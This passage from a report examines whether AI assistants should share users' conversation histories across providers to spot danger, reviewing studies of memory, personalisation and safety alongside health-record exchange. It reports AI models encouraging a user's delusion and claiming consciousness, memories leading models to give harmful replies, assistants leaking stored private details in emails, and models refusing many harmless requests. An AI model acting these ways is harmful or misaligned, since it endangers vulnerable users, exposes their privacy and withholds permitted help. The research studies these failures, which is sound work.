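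The two-point drop measures how much worse an answer is for a vulnerable person when the model responds as if they were anyone. It does not show that the models would have answered better with facts about the user, so the researchers ran a second study that added one, three or five such facts to each question. One version used the facts that professionals ranked as most relevant to safety, and another used the facts that regular users of AI models said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same.

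When the question included more facts, the rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4. The judge that saw the full description still rated the advice about a point lower than the judge that didn't. The facts people would plausibly disclose in one message therefore closed roughly half of the gap. A longer history might close more of it, since the full descriptions had 14 items, but Kempermann and colleagues did not test memory features. They also had not checked their judge against human experts.

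*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with and without a full description of the person asking. Its benchmark, MPS-Bench, has 5,181 scenarios, each with a photograph, a question and a profile of that person. For instance, someone asking about a dish with nuts in it might have an allergy. Without the profile, the models answered directly in 86% to 99% of cases instead of asking for more information, and none scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety. All eight scored higher when given the profile.

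Part of that improvement was built into the scoring, because one of the five criteria was whether the advice fitted the individual. Every profile also described someone at high risk, so a model that treated all users as fragile would not have scored worse for it. The models' reluctance to ask questions may be the more useful result, because Claude can ask Colin why he wants to know about tablets and alcohol without seeing ChatGPT's records.

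An earlier test did check for needless caution. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models a user's profile together with a request. In one example close to Colin's question, a person with depression asks how much of a sleeping drug would be dangerous. The researchers counted how often the models refused requests that were dangerous for the user making them, and how often they refused the same kind of request from a user with an unremarkable profile, such as a healthy adult.

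| Model | Refused when dangerous for the user | Refused when harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| Average of all 18 models | 18.6% | 18.4% |

On average, giving a model the user's profile made almost no difference to whether it refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did use the profiles, but it also refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. Prompting the models to reason step by step about the user improved their results. These models are all old now, and current ones would probably do better.

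Refusal is also a crude measure of safety, since refusing to discuss Colin's tablets could itself put him at risk.

### When harmless memories excuse a harmful request

Most of what an assistant remembers about Colin is ordinary, and ordinary memories can make a harmful request look legitimate. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this intent legitimation. In the paper's example, an assistant refuses a harmful request, but when it remembers that the user goes hiking, it takes the same request to be about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

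The researchers used their benchmark, PS-Bench, to give five models the same harmful requests with and without memories of harmless conversations. They tested five memory systems, each of which retrieved three memories per request. Averaged over the types of request, harmful replies rose in every combination of model and memory system, by 15.8% to 243.7% relative to having no memory.

GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 14.5% of requests without memory and to 29.3% with a memory system called MemU, a rise of 14.8 percentage points. Rises in the study ranged from 3.7 points for GPT-4o mini to 21.9 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. On requests about self-harm, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of harmful replies rose from 1% to between 20% and 40%, depending on the memory system.

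Guo and colleagues then added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as depression, illness, loneliness or money trouble. Harmful replies increased mainly when the theme matched the request. This complicates the case for sharing history. If the pattern holds for self-harm, Colin's earlier talk of feeling low could make a model more likely to respond sympathetically and answer a question that the same talk should make alarming.

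The models in this study are older, and none came from Anthropic or Google. Most of the requests came from standard safety tests, so they were more openly harmful than a question about sleeping tablets. Guo and colleagues reduced the problem considerably by adding a check for whether a memory was making a harmful request seem justified. The effect is probably smaller in a current product with such a check, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention one in their descriptions of their memory features.

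The problem may also grow as memories accumulate, but this is hard to measure because a person's messages change over time too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested an email assistant on a real mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, as the company approached collapse. The assistant broke more rules over time, but so did a version with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

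The researchers froze the memory after every 200 interactions and asked the same 40 questions each time. They counted a violation only if the assistant with memory replied unsafely, the one without memory replied safely, and the unsafe content came from the memory. On simulated work for a medical practice and a university office, violations generally increased with the amount stored. Systems that kept text for a long time and searched it widely had violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while a system limited to recent messages stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. These rates don't show how often such failures happen in normal use, because the researchers chose some of the questions after those questions had caused failures in a pilot.

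These violations were mostly leaks, outdated facts and unauthorised promises, not missed signs of distress. Some of these errors could still happen with a record of someone's moods. In one case, a memory system merged two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a single range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. A system summarising a shared history could similarly merge what Colin said about himself with what he said about his wife.

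Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested coding agents, which exposed passwords more often as routine notes accumulated in their memory. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and steepest for Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the researchers' explanations is that safety instructions lose influence as the surrounding text grows. A safety note about Colin might lose influence in the same way among several hundred messages about recipes and spreadsheets.

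### Five models and one delusional conversation

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a history full of an earlier assistant's mistakes. The researchers, from the City University of New York and King's College London, invented a user called Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. One of them played Lee in ChatGPT in September 2025. Over 116 turns, GPT-5 encouraged the belief, took the name Anima and claimed it was becoming conscious.

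The researchers then gave five models 12 new messages from Lee about matters such as stopping psychiatric medication, hiding his beliefs from a psychiatrist and withdrawing from his family. They tested each message with none of this conversation before it, with the first 50 turns and with all of it. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

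| Model | Risk score as the history grew | Safety score as the history grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rose from 0.77 to 2.12 | Fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Rose from 0.90 to 2.08 | Low throughout, averaging 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | High throughout, averaging 1.91 | Low throughout, averaging 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Fell from 0.33 to 0.04 by turn 50 | Rose from 1.71 to 2.71 by turn 50 |
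| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low throughout, averaging 0.26 | Rose from 1.96 to 2.79 by turn 50, then slipped to 2.47 |

GPT-5.2 noticed more signs of danger when it had more history, as supporters of sharing hope. With no history, it offered Lee perceptual tests to check whether the world was a simulation. With 50 turns of history, it refused to design such tests and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed. With the whole conversation, it quoted his earlier remark that the assistant was the only part of reality he felt certain of, and called it a red flag.

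Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, did worse with more history. With no history, it told Lee that the patterns he was noticing could be signs of an approaching crisis. With 50 turns of history, it still urged him to keep taking his mood stabilisers, but its reason was that they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. Nicholls and colleagues describe the difference as whether a model treats earlier dialogue as "a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate."

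The researchers collected only one reply for most combinations, and all the histories came from a single conversation. They also presented Anima's words to each model as its own earlier replies, so Claude apologised to Lee for encouraging a delusion it had never discussed with him. A model might be more likely to reject replies labelled as another company's. But *SimAI* (2026), which used the same scoring with 42 simulated users, also found Claude Opus 4.5 safer than GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, although this time GPT-4o was riskier than Gemini 3 Pro.

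In another test, Moore and colleagues found that 100 extra messages made GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model than GPT-5.2, about 4 percentage points more likely to show delusional behaviour and about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. This may be compatible with GPT-5.2's improvement, which came between no history and 50 turns and then levelled off, because Moore and colleagues added messages to conversations that already had up to 20. A modest amount of history may be enough for a model to notice the danger, after which more history mostly leads the model to adopt the user's way of talking. Claude's small decline after turn 50 fits this explanation, though nobody has tested it on one set of conversations.

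Some models miss the danger even when they have the full history. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated man gradually developing psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to describe his state in clinical terms on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7, GPT-4o on day 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on day 26. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never did. GPT-5.1 Instant did so consistently from day 21, but it never advised the man to take a break from talking to it.

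Sterna and colleagues considered Claude Haiku 4.5's reaction premature. They had no second script about a man who was merely tired and suspicious of technology, so their test can't distinguish good judgement from a low threshold for alarm.

Remembering a crisis doesn't ensure good support afterwards either. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran 14,256 simulations based on the donated chat histories of 22 people. An assistant with memory went through 30 ordinary sessions with each simulated user, then a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety, and then further sessions. It often recommended steps before the simulated user was ready for them, especially when recovery had stalled. It also often left out support that clinicians expected, such as following up and planning what to do next. The researchers tested only one model, Gemma 4, and always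 gave it memory, so the study doesn't show whether it would have done worse without memory.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because the histories they used had different content. Facts about a person's vulnerability helped models somewhat in Kempermann's and Sun's studies, while memories of everyday life made models less careful in Guo's. Lee's conversation, which was full of encouragement from an assistant, made some models safer and others more dangerous. Colin's joined history would contain all three kinds of content, with one bleak remark, many ordinary messages and the replies of three assistants.

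How the software chooses what to show the model also matters. Many memory systems look for old text that resembles the new message. When Colin asks about tablets and alcohol, such a system would probably find his prescription or his trouble sleeping, which would make the question look routine. It would probably miss his remark about next winter, which shares almost no words with the question. OpenAI's safety summaries avoid this problem by selecting for risk instead of resemblance.

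The studies seem to disagree about whether summaries are safer than full text. For four of the five models Guo and colleagues tested, harmful replies rose least with a system that stores fairly abstract memories. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found more violations in systems that relied on summaries. Both could be right, because vivid details can provide an excuse for a harmful request and a careless summary can introduce a false fact. A short, dated note that quotes Colin and covers a single concern might avoid both problems, though none of these studies tested such a note by itself.

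Even a single score, which reveals much less than a transcript, might help. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), which used simulated users based on Reddit posts, conversations escalated less when the chatbot's replies took account of a score for delusion-related language. But the study measured only language, so it doesn't show whether a real person would have become less deluded or distressed.

Whether more history helps a model notice danger probably depends most on its training. GPT-5 encouraged Lee's delusion in September 2025, and GPT-5.2 resisted it in the same conversation that December. In Peart and colleagues' test with scattered remarks, GPT-5.5 had every remark but rarely gave the reply that support workers expected, while Claude Opus 5 usually gave it. The same shared history could therefore make one assistant safer and another more dangerous. OpenAI's gains also came from a model it had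 trained to use this kind of context. Claude and Gemini have presumably had no training on OpenAI's notes, so they might ignore them or overreact.

### A test across several providers

Researchers could test the effect of joining histories directly, without using any real person's data. They would write many histories like Colin's, each divided among three assistants. Half of the users would be in danger. The other half would be their twins, who make the same ambiguous remarks for harmless reasons that appear elsewhere in their histories. Colin's twin can't picture himself being around next winter because he is moving to Spain, and he is writing handover notes because he has resigned. The twins matter because a joined history could also prevent false alarms by showing the assistant a harmless explanation, such as the move to Spain.

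Every history would end with the same question about tablets and alcohol. The researchers would ask current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google this question, and vary what each model receives beforehand.

| What the model receives first | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How the model answers a stranger |
| Its own part of the history | A split history, as now |
| All three parts in full | A shared history |
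| All three parts without the assistants' replies | Whether earlier replies mislead the model |
| Its own part and a short warning | Warning sharing |
| Its own part and harmless chat as long as the other two parts | Whether length alone changes the answer |

The memory would stay fixed while the model answered, as in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study. Clinicians who didn't know what the model had received would judge whether each reply suited the user's real situation. They would record the share of users in danger whose reply ignored it (missed danger) and the share of safe users whom the model treated as at risk (false alarms). Both rates are necessary because a model could avoid missing any danger by treating every user as at risk.

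The test would need many safe users. If a model raised no false alarms with 300 of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). At that rate, false alarms far outnumbered true ones in the earlier calculation. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 safe users with no false alarms. Few teams could write that many histories by hand, so most would need simulation software like that described in *SimAI*, with clinicians checking a sample.

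If models given the full shared history missed less danger without raising more false alarms, the case for sharing would be much stronger than it is now. If the short warning worked equally well, companies would have little safety reason to exchange transcripts. One provider's model may well improve while another's gets worse, in which case a single rule for all assistants would be a mistake.

Outside researchers could run most of this through the providers' APIs, but that would leave out the memory and safety systems in the finished products, which only the companies can test thoroughly. OpenAI already has a set of test conversations in which the danger is spread over several chats, and it could start by letting Anthropic and Google run them on Claude and Gemini.

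## Whether joining up health records made patients safer

Patients had split histories long before AI assistants existed. Someone may have separate records with a family doctor, a heart specialist and two hospitals. Kern, Aucapina and colleagues (2026), in *Care Coordination and Hospitalization in Older Adults*, studied 400 New Yorkers aged 65 or over whose care was especially scattered. These patients typically saw eight different doctors in a year, and only about a quarter of their visits were to the doctor they saw most often.

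Governments have spent heavily on joining these records. In 1998 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said that a man from Bradford who fell ill in Birmingham should find a doctor there with the information to treat him. A £13 billion programme followed. Bowden and Coiera (2017) point out in *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* that most such projects began before anyone had much evidence that they would help.

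Health information exchange is the electronic sharing of patient records between separate health care organisations. *Outcomes From Health Information Exchange* (Hersh, Totten and colleagues, 2015) describes the three forms that American officials distinguish. Each form resembles one of the proposals for assistants.

| Form of exchange | What happens | Nearest proposal for assistants |
|---|---|---|
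| Directed | One clinician sends information to another | Warning sharing |
| Query-based | A clinician looks up what others have recorded | A shared history |
| Consumer-mediated | The patient gathers the information and controls its use | Portability |

### Patients with many doctors

Patients with scattered care tend to fare worse. In *Healthcare fragmentation, multimorbidity, potentially inappropriate medication, and mortality* (2023), Prior, Vestergaard and colleagues counted the contacts that 4.7 million Danish adults had with clinics and hospital departments in 2017, then checked their prescriptions and deaths in 2018. Compared with people who used a single provider, those who had less than a quarter of their contacts with their most-used provider died at 2.6 times the rate and spent 49% more time on potentially inappropriate medication, such as drugs that interact badly or sedatives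 taken for too long. Both figures are adjusted for age, income, education and 39 long-term conditions.

These figures can't show that scattered care caused the harm. Someone with heart failure sees more departments and is also more likely to die, and a list of diagnoses doesn't capture how ill a person is. People with 20 or more separate courses of hospital treatment in the year died at almost 11 times the rate of people with none, but the appointments themselves are unlikely to have caused that difference.

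Prior and colleagues suggest that the number of general practices a person uses is a fairer test, since severe illness is rarely a reason to see several GPs. People who used five or more practices spent 2.3 times as long on inappropriate medication as people who used none. But people who never see a GP also get few prescriptions, which may explain some of the difference.

Seeing several doctors can also benefit a patient. *Association of polydoctoring and mortality among persons over 85 years with multimorbidity*, a Japanese study, found lower mortality among people with two to four conditions who saw several specialists. People with five or more conditions had no such advantage, and people without a primary care doctor died at a higher rate.

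A patient with scattered care may lack both a complete record and a doctor who knows them. Joining up records addresses only the first problem, and some of the better results come from giving patients a person to support them instead. *Effects of a standardized community health worker intervention on hospitalization* pooled three trials in which community health workers supported disadvantaged patients with several chronic conditions. The average number of hospital stays per patient fell from 0.34 to 0.27, and the share of stays outside the patient's main health system fell from 35% to 19%.

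Kern and colleagues had less success with care coordinators. They randomly chose about half of their 400 patients for a phone call offering help before any emergency arose. Of the 45 who reported problems with coordination, 36 declined it, most often because they were already passing information between their doctors themselves. The calls did not reduce emergency visits or hospital stays. But only 13 people in the group that got the calls, and 17 in the other group, got a coordinator, so the trial is weak evidence on whether coordination works.

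Those patients passed information between their doctors themselves, much as users would have to move their histories between assistants under portability. They knew their doctors weren't communicating and had the energy to do something about it. Colin, the invented bookkeeper, might have neither the knowledge nor the energy during a crisis.

### Fewer repeat tests, little evidence about harm

Shared records seem to save some money. Hersh and colleagues reviewed 34 studies, and all seven that looked at scans in emergency departments found that doctors ordered fewer of them when they could use a health information exchange. Most studies of laboratory tests also found savings. Five studies found some reduction in hospital admissions, and three found none.

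None of the 34 studies measured deaths or illness, and none reported looking for harm from the sharing itself. Most compared past patients whose doctors had used an exchange with patients whose doctors hadn't, so other differences between the groups could explain the results. The only two randomised trials found no benefit. In one, software used exchange data to help clinicians manage patients' medication. The clinicians found more cases of patients not taking it properly, but patients took it no more reliably afterwards. Similarly, a shared history might help AI assistants identify more people in danger without giving them a better way to help.

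Even the savings are hard to interpret. Bowden and Coiera describe an American emergency department where use of an exchange was associated with 52% fewer laboratory tests, but the researchers didn't check whether doctors skipped any tests they should have ordered. *Health Information Exchange*, a review of work from 2023, covers a later study in which hospitals in an exchange did not repeat fewer scans.

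Li, Clarke and colleagues (2022) reviewed 12 studies in *The Impact of Electronic Health Record Interoperability on Safety and Quality*. Several had encouraging results on medication, but the reviewers concluded that the benefits remain unclear. The largest study followed 241,510 patients with diabetes as 17 hospitals gradually adopted a record shared with outpatient clinics. The share of patients who returned to an emergency department in the month after leaving hospital differed by only 0.3 percentage points between the old and new systems, and the share readmitted differed by 0.1 points.

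One study did find fewer deaths in hospital. *The Impact of Health Information Exchange on In-Hospital and Postdischarge Mortality* (Turbow, Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) covered Americans with Alzheimer disease who went back into hospital within 30 days. These patients often can't explain their own history, so a shared record should matter more to them than to most. Patients who went to a different hospital in the same exchange had 39% lower odds of dying there than patients who returned to the original hospital. There was no such difference in the month after they went home.

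Better information probably can't explain this result, because the comparison group went back to the hospital that already had their records, and an exchange could at best give another hospital the same information. Something else about the patients or hospitals must have differed, or chance played a part, since the result rests on 29 deaths in 601 hospital stays. It is more useful to compare patients who changed hospitals with and without a shared exchange. Of those with a shared exchange, 4.8% died in hospital, compared with 6.4% of those without. The lower rate is consistent with exchanges making patients safer, but these raw figures don't allow for differences between the patients.

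### How often anyone looked

Clinicians often didn't open the shared record. Bowden and Coiera report that staff in English out-of-hours and walk-in centres opened it in 4% of visits, and in 21% of visits where the patient had one. In Memphis emergency departments the figure was 6.8%. Use was higher overall in Israeli hospitals, but in one study their doctors viewed records from their own organisation in 26.9% of cases and outside records in only 4.3%. More recently, emergency clinicians interviewed for *Influences on Emergency Clinician Use of Health Information Exchange* estimated that they used an exchange for about 20% of their patients.

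Some of this low use is sensible, because most visits don't need outside records. In a New York study that Bowden and Coiera cite, a third of emergency patients had a gap in their information, and in a third of those cases the missing information was important. A perfect exchange would therefore have supplied important information for about one patient in nine. Doctors don't always know which patients those are, so low use may still cause harm.

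How easily doctors can use shared records also matters. *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians* reports that only 11% to 19% of American family doctors, depending on the type of document, often received outside documents automatically, found them easily and then easily found what they needed inside.

Scotland's record was among the smallest and most heavily used. It contained little beyond a patient's medicines and bad reactions to drugs, and GPs opened it 46 times a month on average. English GPs opened their country's somewhat fuller summary 3.2 times a month. The English system was newer and had been halted for a time, so the difference in record size can't explain the whole gap. Still, Scotland's experience suggests that a short record with an obvious use can be more useful to a busy reader than a long one.

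### Databases that look for a pattern

Prescription drug monitoring programmes are the closest medical parallel to detecting danger across assistants, because they are meant to reveal a pattern that no single doctor can see. If Colin got a month's supply of sleeping tablets from each of four doctors, each prescription would look ordinary, but the combined amount could be lethal. *Fighting abuse with prescription tracking* explains that such "doctor shopping", in which doctors don't know about each other's prescriptions, contributed to the American opioid crisis.

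The programmes are state databases of prescriptions for risky drugs such as opioids, sedatives and stimulants. Before prescribing or dispensing one, a doctor or pharmacist can look up what the patient has already received. In Australia, researchers usually define seeing multiple prescribers as seeing four or more within 90 days, according to *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation on Rates and Characteristics*. A computer can apply this rule without interpreting what the patient has said.

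By 2020 every American state except Missouri had a prescription drug monitoring programme. *Prescription drug monitoring programs use mandates and prescription stimulant and depressant quantities* reports that only a small fraction of prescribers signed up and checked the records while this was optional. Many states then made checking compulsory. *Opioid deprescribing*, a review of opioid policies, reports that compulsory use makes the programmes more effective. Some states also share data with each other or send prescribers reports they haven't asked for.

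Prescription monitoring reports have some of the best evidence behind them. *Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain* found only one controlled trial of prescription monitoring. The trial included 754 patients who had used at least three prescribers and three pharmacies within three months. The researchers randomly chose a group of these patients and sent each patient's prescription history to all of that patient's prescribers, with a letter about safer prescribing. Over the next year, the number of prescribers these patients used fell by about 24% compared with the other patients, the number of pharmacies by 16% and the number of opioid prescriptions by 15%. The researchers did not measure overdoses.

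The trial resembles sharing warnings more than sharing histories. Prescribers heard only about patients who had already crossed a threshold, and the letter included advice on what to do. A warning between AI companies could include similar advice, such as asking the user how they are and still answering questions about medication. But prescribers also received the prescription history, so they could check the pattern themselves, which a company that received only a warning about Colin couldn't do.

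Evidence about overdoses and other harm is weaker because it mostly compares states, which differ in many other ways. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* describes a study of the years 2003 to 2009, in which intentional opioid exposures reported to poison centres rose by 1.91% a quarter in states without a programme and by 0.2% in states with one (roughly 8% and 1% a year). Another measure, based on people entering drug treatment, showed no clear difference. A later analysis of Medicaid, the American insurance scheme for people on low incomes, found about 9% fewer opioid prescriptions with the programmes, and fewer opioid-related hospital stays and emergency visits (*Exploring Non-Pharmacological Interventions as Part of Multimodal Management to Prevent Opioid Misuse*).

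Comparing a state before and after it starts a programme is no easier. *Prescription drug monitoring and drug overdose mortality* (Li, Brady and colleagues, 2014) reports that America's death rate from drug overdoses rose by 96% between 1999 and 2008. Deaths could therefore rise after a programme began even if it was saving lives.

The programmes may also harm some of the people they identify. *Opioid deprescribing* cites research linking the programmes to more heroin overdoses. When a doctor refuses a prescription because of a worrying history, the patient is still in pain or dependent on the drug, and may buy something more dangerous on the street. The review also reports that checking sometimes damages trust and leaves pain undertreated. If a warning made Claude refuse to discuss Colin's tablets, he could likewise take his question to an assistant with fewer safeguards.

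### What a record passes on besides facts

A shared record spreads mistakes as well as facts. Bowden and Coiera report that 36% of clinicians surveyed in Scotland had come across shared medicine lists that didn't match what patients told them, though either the list or the patient may have been wrong. Joining systems also creates new errors. Li and colleagues describe an analysis of 2,625 reports of safety incidents involving health technology, of which 209 (8%) came from problems between systems that were supposed to work together. Slightly more than half of those 209 reached a patient without causing direct harm.

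Doctors also pass on opinions. In a 2018 experiment, which *Words Matter* summarises, Goddu and colleagues randomly assigned medical students and junior doctors to read a description, in either neutral or biased language, of a patient with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that can cause severe pain. Those who read the biased version had a more negative view of the patient and were less likely to recommend opioid pain relief. Because the readers were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the wording caused the difference. But they were responding to a written case, so the experiment doesn't show how often real patients get worse treatment for this reason.

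Estimates of how common stigmatising language is in health records vary with the definition. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* searched for a short list of well-known words about diabetes, drug use and chronic pain, and found them in 1 in 40 hospital admission notes. A large study with a broader definition, cited in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, found stigmatising language in 43% to 59% of notes, depending on the type. Such language is more common in notes about Black patients.

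Quoting the patient doesn't necessarily solve this. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* gives the example of a doctor who put a patient's phrase "busted open" in quotation marks, which drew attention to how the patient talked. A safety note about Colin could quote him accurately and still sound doubtful or mocking. A label such as "attention-seeking" would be worse. It could pass from one assistant to the next, and Colin couldn't tell from their replies why the tone had changed.

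Nobody seems to have repeated Goddu's experiment with assistants that share notes, but other people's opinions affect an assistant's medical advice. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, added remarks from family or friends who played down a patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, the share of answers in which ChatGPT Health changed how urgently it recommended care rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Slightly over half of all changes were towards less urgent care.

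### ChatGPT with a medical record

ChatGPT Health brings together medical records and an assistant's history. When OpenAI launched it for a small group in January 2026, it kept health chats in a separate space with their own memories. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), ChatGPT could bring facts from ordinary chats into the health space, but nothing from that space could leave it.

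Users didn't keep to this arrangement. Six months later, OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 70% of the health conversations among people with access took place outside the health space. A member of its health team told reporters that people struggle to separate their health from everything else they talk about (Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*). Since July, ChatGPT has been able to use connected records in any conversation, for example to account for an allergy when suggesting a restaurant. The feature is available only in the United States.

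The separation has since weakened in other ways. In July, ChatGPT asked before using connected records unless the user had chosen to always allow it. By late November, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the default was to "allow low-risk actions", which presumably include reading the records. ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from the records, but it can create them from conversations that use the records. OpenAI said in July that it did not train its main models on such conversations, but its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, allows this training, depending on the user's settings. Users who want the old separation can create a project with project-only memory.

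If Colin lived in the United States and connected his records to ChatGPT, it might learn about his week in hospital two winters ago, which he has never mentioned to any assistant. But ChatGPT can't write to his doctor's records, so his doctor still wouldn't know about his remark in January. Claude and Gemini wouldn't learn about the hospital stay unless he passed the information on himself.

More medical information can also make an assistant miss danger, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found when they tested the January version of ChatGPT Health. They wrote a case about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. Given only the symptoms and history, ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 tests. When the researchers added normal blood test results, it showed the banner in none of the 16. Those results didn't show whether the patient was safe. ChatGPT Health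 did recommend seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, with or without the test results.

The additional information helped in other cases. With test results and measurements such as blood pressure, ChatGPT Health correctly judged how urgently someone needed care 78% of the time, compared with 55% without them. Most of the improvement came from no longer sending people with minor complaints to a doctor. Its accuracy in the emergency tests did not improve. It recommended care that was too slow in 52% of them, though this figure comes from only two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes. It recognised all the textbook emergencies, such as stroke. OpenAI told Fierce Healthcare in July that its latest models correctly recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time in its own evaluations.

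In September OpenAI announced tools that let health care organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records, so hospitals may soon use it with their own records (Broderick (2026), in *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). The consumer version is a separate product that isn't for use by doctors or insurers under HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records. OpenAI says it isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment.

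### Where the comparison breaks down

Health systems can match records to people more easily than AI companies can. Every Dane gets a ten-digit personal number at birth or immigration, which let Prior and colleagues follow 4.7 million people across clinics and hospitals. AI companies have no such number for Colin. Matching email addresses would miss his work account, and he can also open an account under any name.

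Medical records are also less open to interpretation than conversations. A prescription lists a drug, a dose and a date, so a monitoring programme can simply count prescriptions. Colin's remark that he can't picture himself being around next winter has no standard code, and its meaning depends on what he said before and after it. If joining prescription lists still produces errors, joining conversations will probably produce more.

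Low use of shared medical records, by contrast, is a poor argument against sharing between assistants. Doctors leave records unopened because they are busy and the software is awkward. An AI company can include a note in its model's input every time, so its settings would determine whether checking is optional or compulsory. But Peart and colleagues' test showed that having the note doesn't ensure that the model acts on it.

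Doctors also have a professional duty to their patients and training in how to respond to danger. No comparable rules set out what Claude would have to do with a warning from OpenAI. Doctors can examine a patient, arrange another appointment or get a colleague's help. If they doubt another doctor's note, they can ring that doctor to ask what it meant. Claude can ask Colin about a warning it doubts, but it has no way to check with ChatGPT.

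## What shared histories expose and what people stop saying

Combining records can change what people put into them. A patient who expects every doctor in town to read about a stay on a psychiatric ward may not mention it to any of them. If Colin, the invented bookkeeper, knew that three assistants would read whatever he typed, he might keep his remark about next winter to himself, and then no assistant would have it. A shared history could lose some of the signs of danger that justify creating it. How many it loses depends on what it exposes about people and how they react when they find out.

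### Memory that users can't see

Users often can't tell what today's assistants have saved about them. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited five assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal details, on topics such as health, money and family, that were unusual enough to be hard for an assistant to guess. The invented people mentioned these details while asking for everyday help, but never asked an assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the saved memory. They read any memory page the assistant offered users and asked the assistant about each detail ("Do you remember my...?").

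| Assistant | Details on the memory page | Details recovered by specific questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% |

The gap that Jarin and colleagues describe as about 20% is in percentage points. On average, the memory pages showed 21% of the details and specific questions recovered 42%, so users could see only about half of what the assistants could bring up. Much of the gap comes from Gemini and Copilot, whose memory pages showed nothing. Claude had no gap.

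When asked a general question about what it remembered, ChatGPT listed 31.3% of the details, fewer than its memory page showed. Some details came out only when a task called for them, including self-harm, which direct questions had not revealed. So Colin could check his memory page, ask ChatGPT what it knows about him and still be wrong about what it might reveal.

The researchers also deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still answered 26.7% of the specific questions correctly, Copilot 23.8%, Replika 13.4% and Claude 0.6%. Gemini answered none correctly, although it revealed a few details in response to other kinds of prompt. A longer wait might have lowered these figures, since providers acknowledge that deletion takes time.

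People can also add to memory by accident. When the invented people pasted in an email or document that contained words such as "remember", the share of details stored rose from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude and from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot. Someone who pastes in a hospital letter for help with a reply may be saving its contents permanently.

The audit covered only two invented people and free accounts, and the products change every few months. The exact percentages probably won't last, but they are a reason to doubt any plan that relies on users to check a shared history.

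### Private details in the wrong place

An assistant can also reveal a detail to someone who was never supposed to have it. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that CIMemories, the test behind the 69% figure mentioned earlier, gives a model a user's stored memories and then a task such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Labels mark which details would be inappropriate to share for each task, such as medical history in a loan application. Colin's letter to his landlord is a similar task, and with a shared history, the model writing it might also have details about his antidepressants, his separation and his worries about work.

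In the FORGETMENOT audit, Gemini could also send emails. In 31.9% of attempts, the email revealed a stored detail that nobody had mentioned in the current conversation, such as a miscarriage or heavy drinking with blackouts. Jarin and colleagues wrote their prompts to provoke such leaks, so this is not the rate in ordinary use, but the leaked details went to people outside the conversation, who could keep them.

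Perhaps more often, only the user sees the remembered detail, but it appears in an answer where it doesn't belong. *PersistBench* tested 18 models on 200 questions for which some of the user's memories were irrelevant. In the median model, those memories distorted the answer in 53% of cases. GPT-5.2 failed in 4%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 18%, Gemini 3 Pro in 59.5% and one version of Qwen in 91%. These rates are much higher than users would normally see, because the benchmark used cases selected for being hard for other models and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers went wrong.

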